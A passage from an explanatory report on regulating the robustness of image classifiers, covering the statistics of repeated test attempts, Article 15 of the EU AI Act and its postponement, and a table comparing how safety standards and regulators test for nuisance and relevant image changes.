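Reusing the same test images also weakens the evidence. Suppose the plan allows at most 3 missed changes in 200 pairs. A version that truly misses 5% has about a 0.9% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tries ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 9%. The manufacturer should therefore record every attempt and set aside some pairs for a final test of the version it wants to release.

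### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to maintain it throughout their use. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article doesn't specify which image changes to test or set numerical thresholds, leaving these details largely to technical standards.

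The EU's 2026 Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the second group includes medical devices that need an outside assessment. Vehicles are largely exempt from the Act's direct duties because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval law.

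### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Tests of nuisance changes | Tests of relevant changes | Numerical pass marks | Independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Yes, for conditions that could trigger a hazard | Only if the developer's hazard analysis calls for them | Developer sets them | Through ISO 26262 reviews where these apply |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, across the specified range of inputs | Indirectly, through the search for unintended functions | Every test needs one; developer sets the value | Evaluation of the argument; separate test makers in BSI's case |
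| UL 4600 | The case must address them; no fixed tests | The case must address perception failures; no fixed tests | No | Required |
| UN regulation | On the whole driving system | On the whole driving system | No single figure | Audit and approval authority |
| US Standard No. 127 | Daylight and darkness | Two checks for needless braking | Yes | No prior approval; NHTSA can test cars on sale |
| FDA draft guidance | Recommended, through repeatability and reproducibility | No matched pairs | Manufacturer proposes them | FDA reviews the submission |
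| EU AI Act, Article 15 | General duty of robustness | General duty of accuracy | No | Outside assessors for many medical devices |

The column on relevant changes is the weakest, because none of these regimes explicitly requires a missed-change rate on matched pairs. A developer could therefore satisfy any of them without measuring over-invariance directly. Before the supplier runs the tests, a hospital or car maker buying a classifier can close this gap with a contract that specifies the relevant changes, the number of expert-checked pairs and the highest acceptable missed-change rate.
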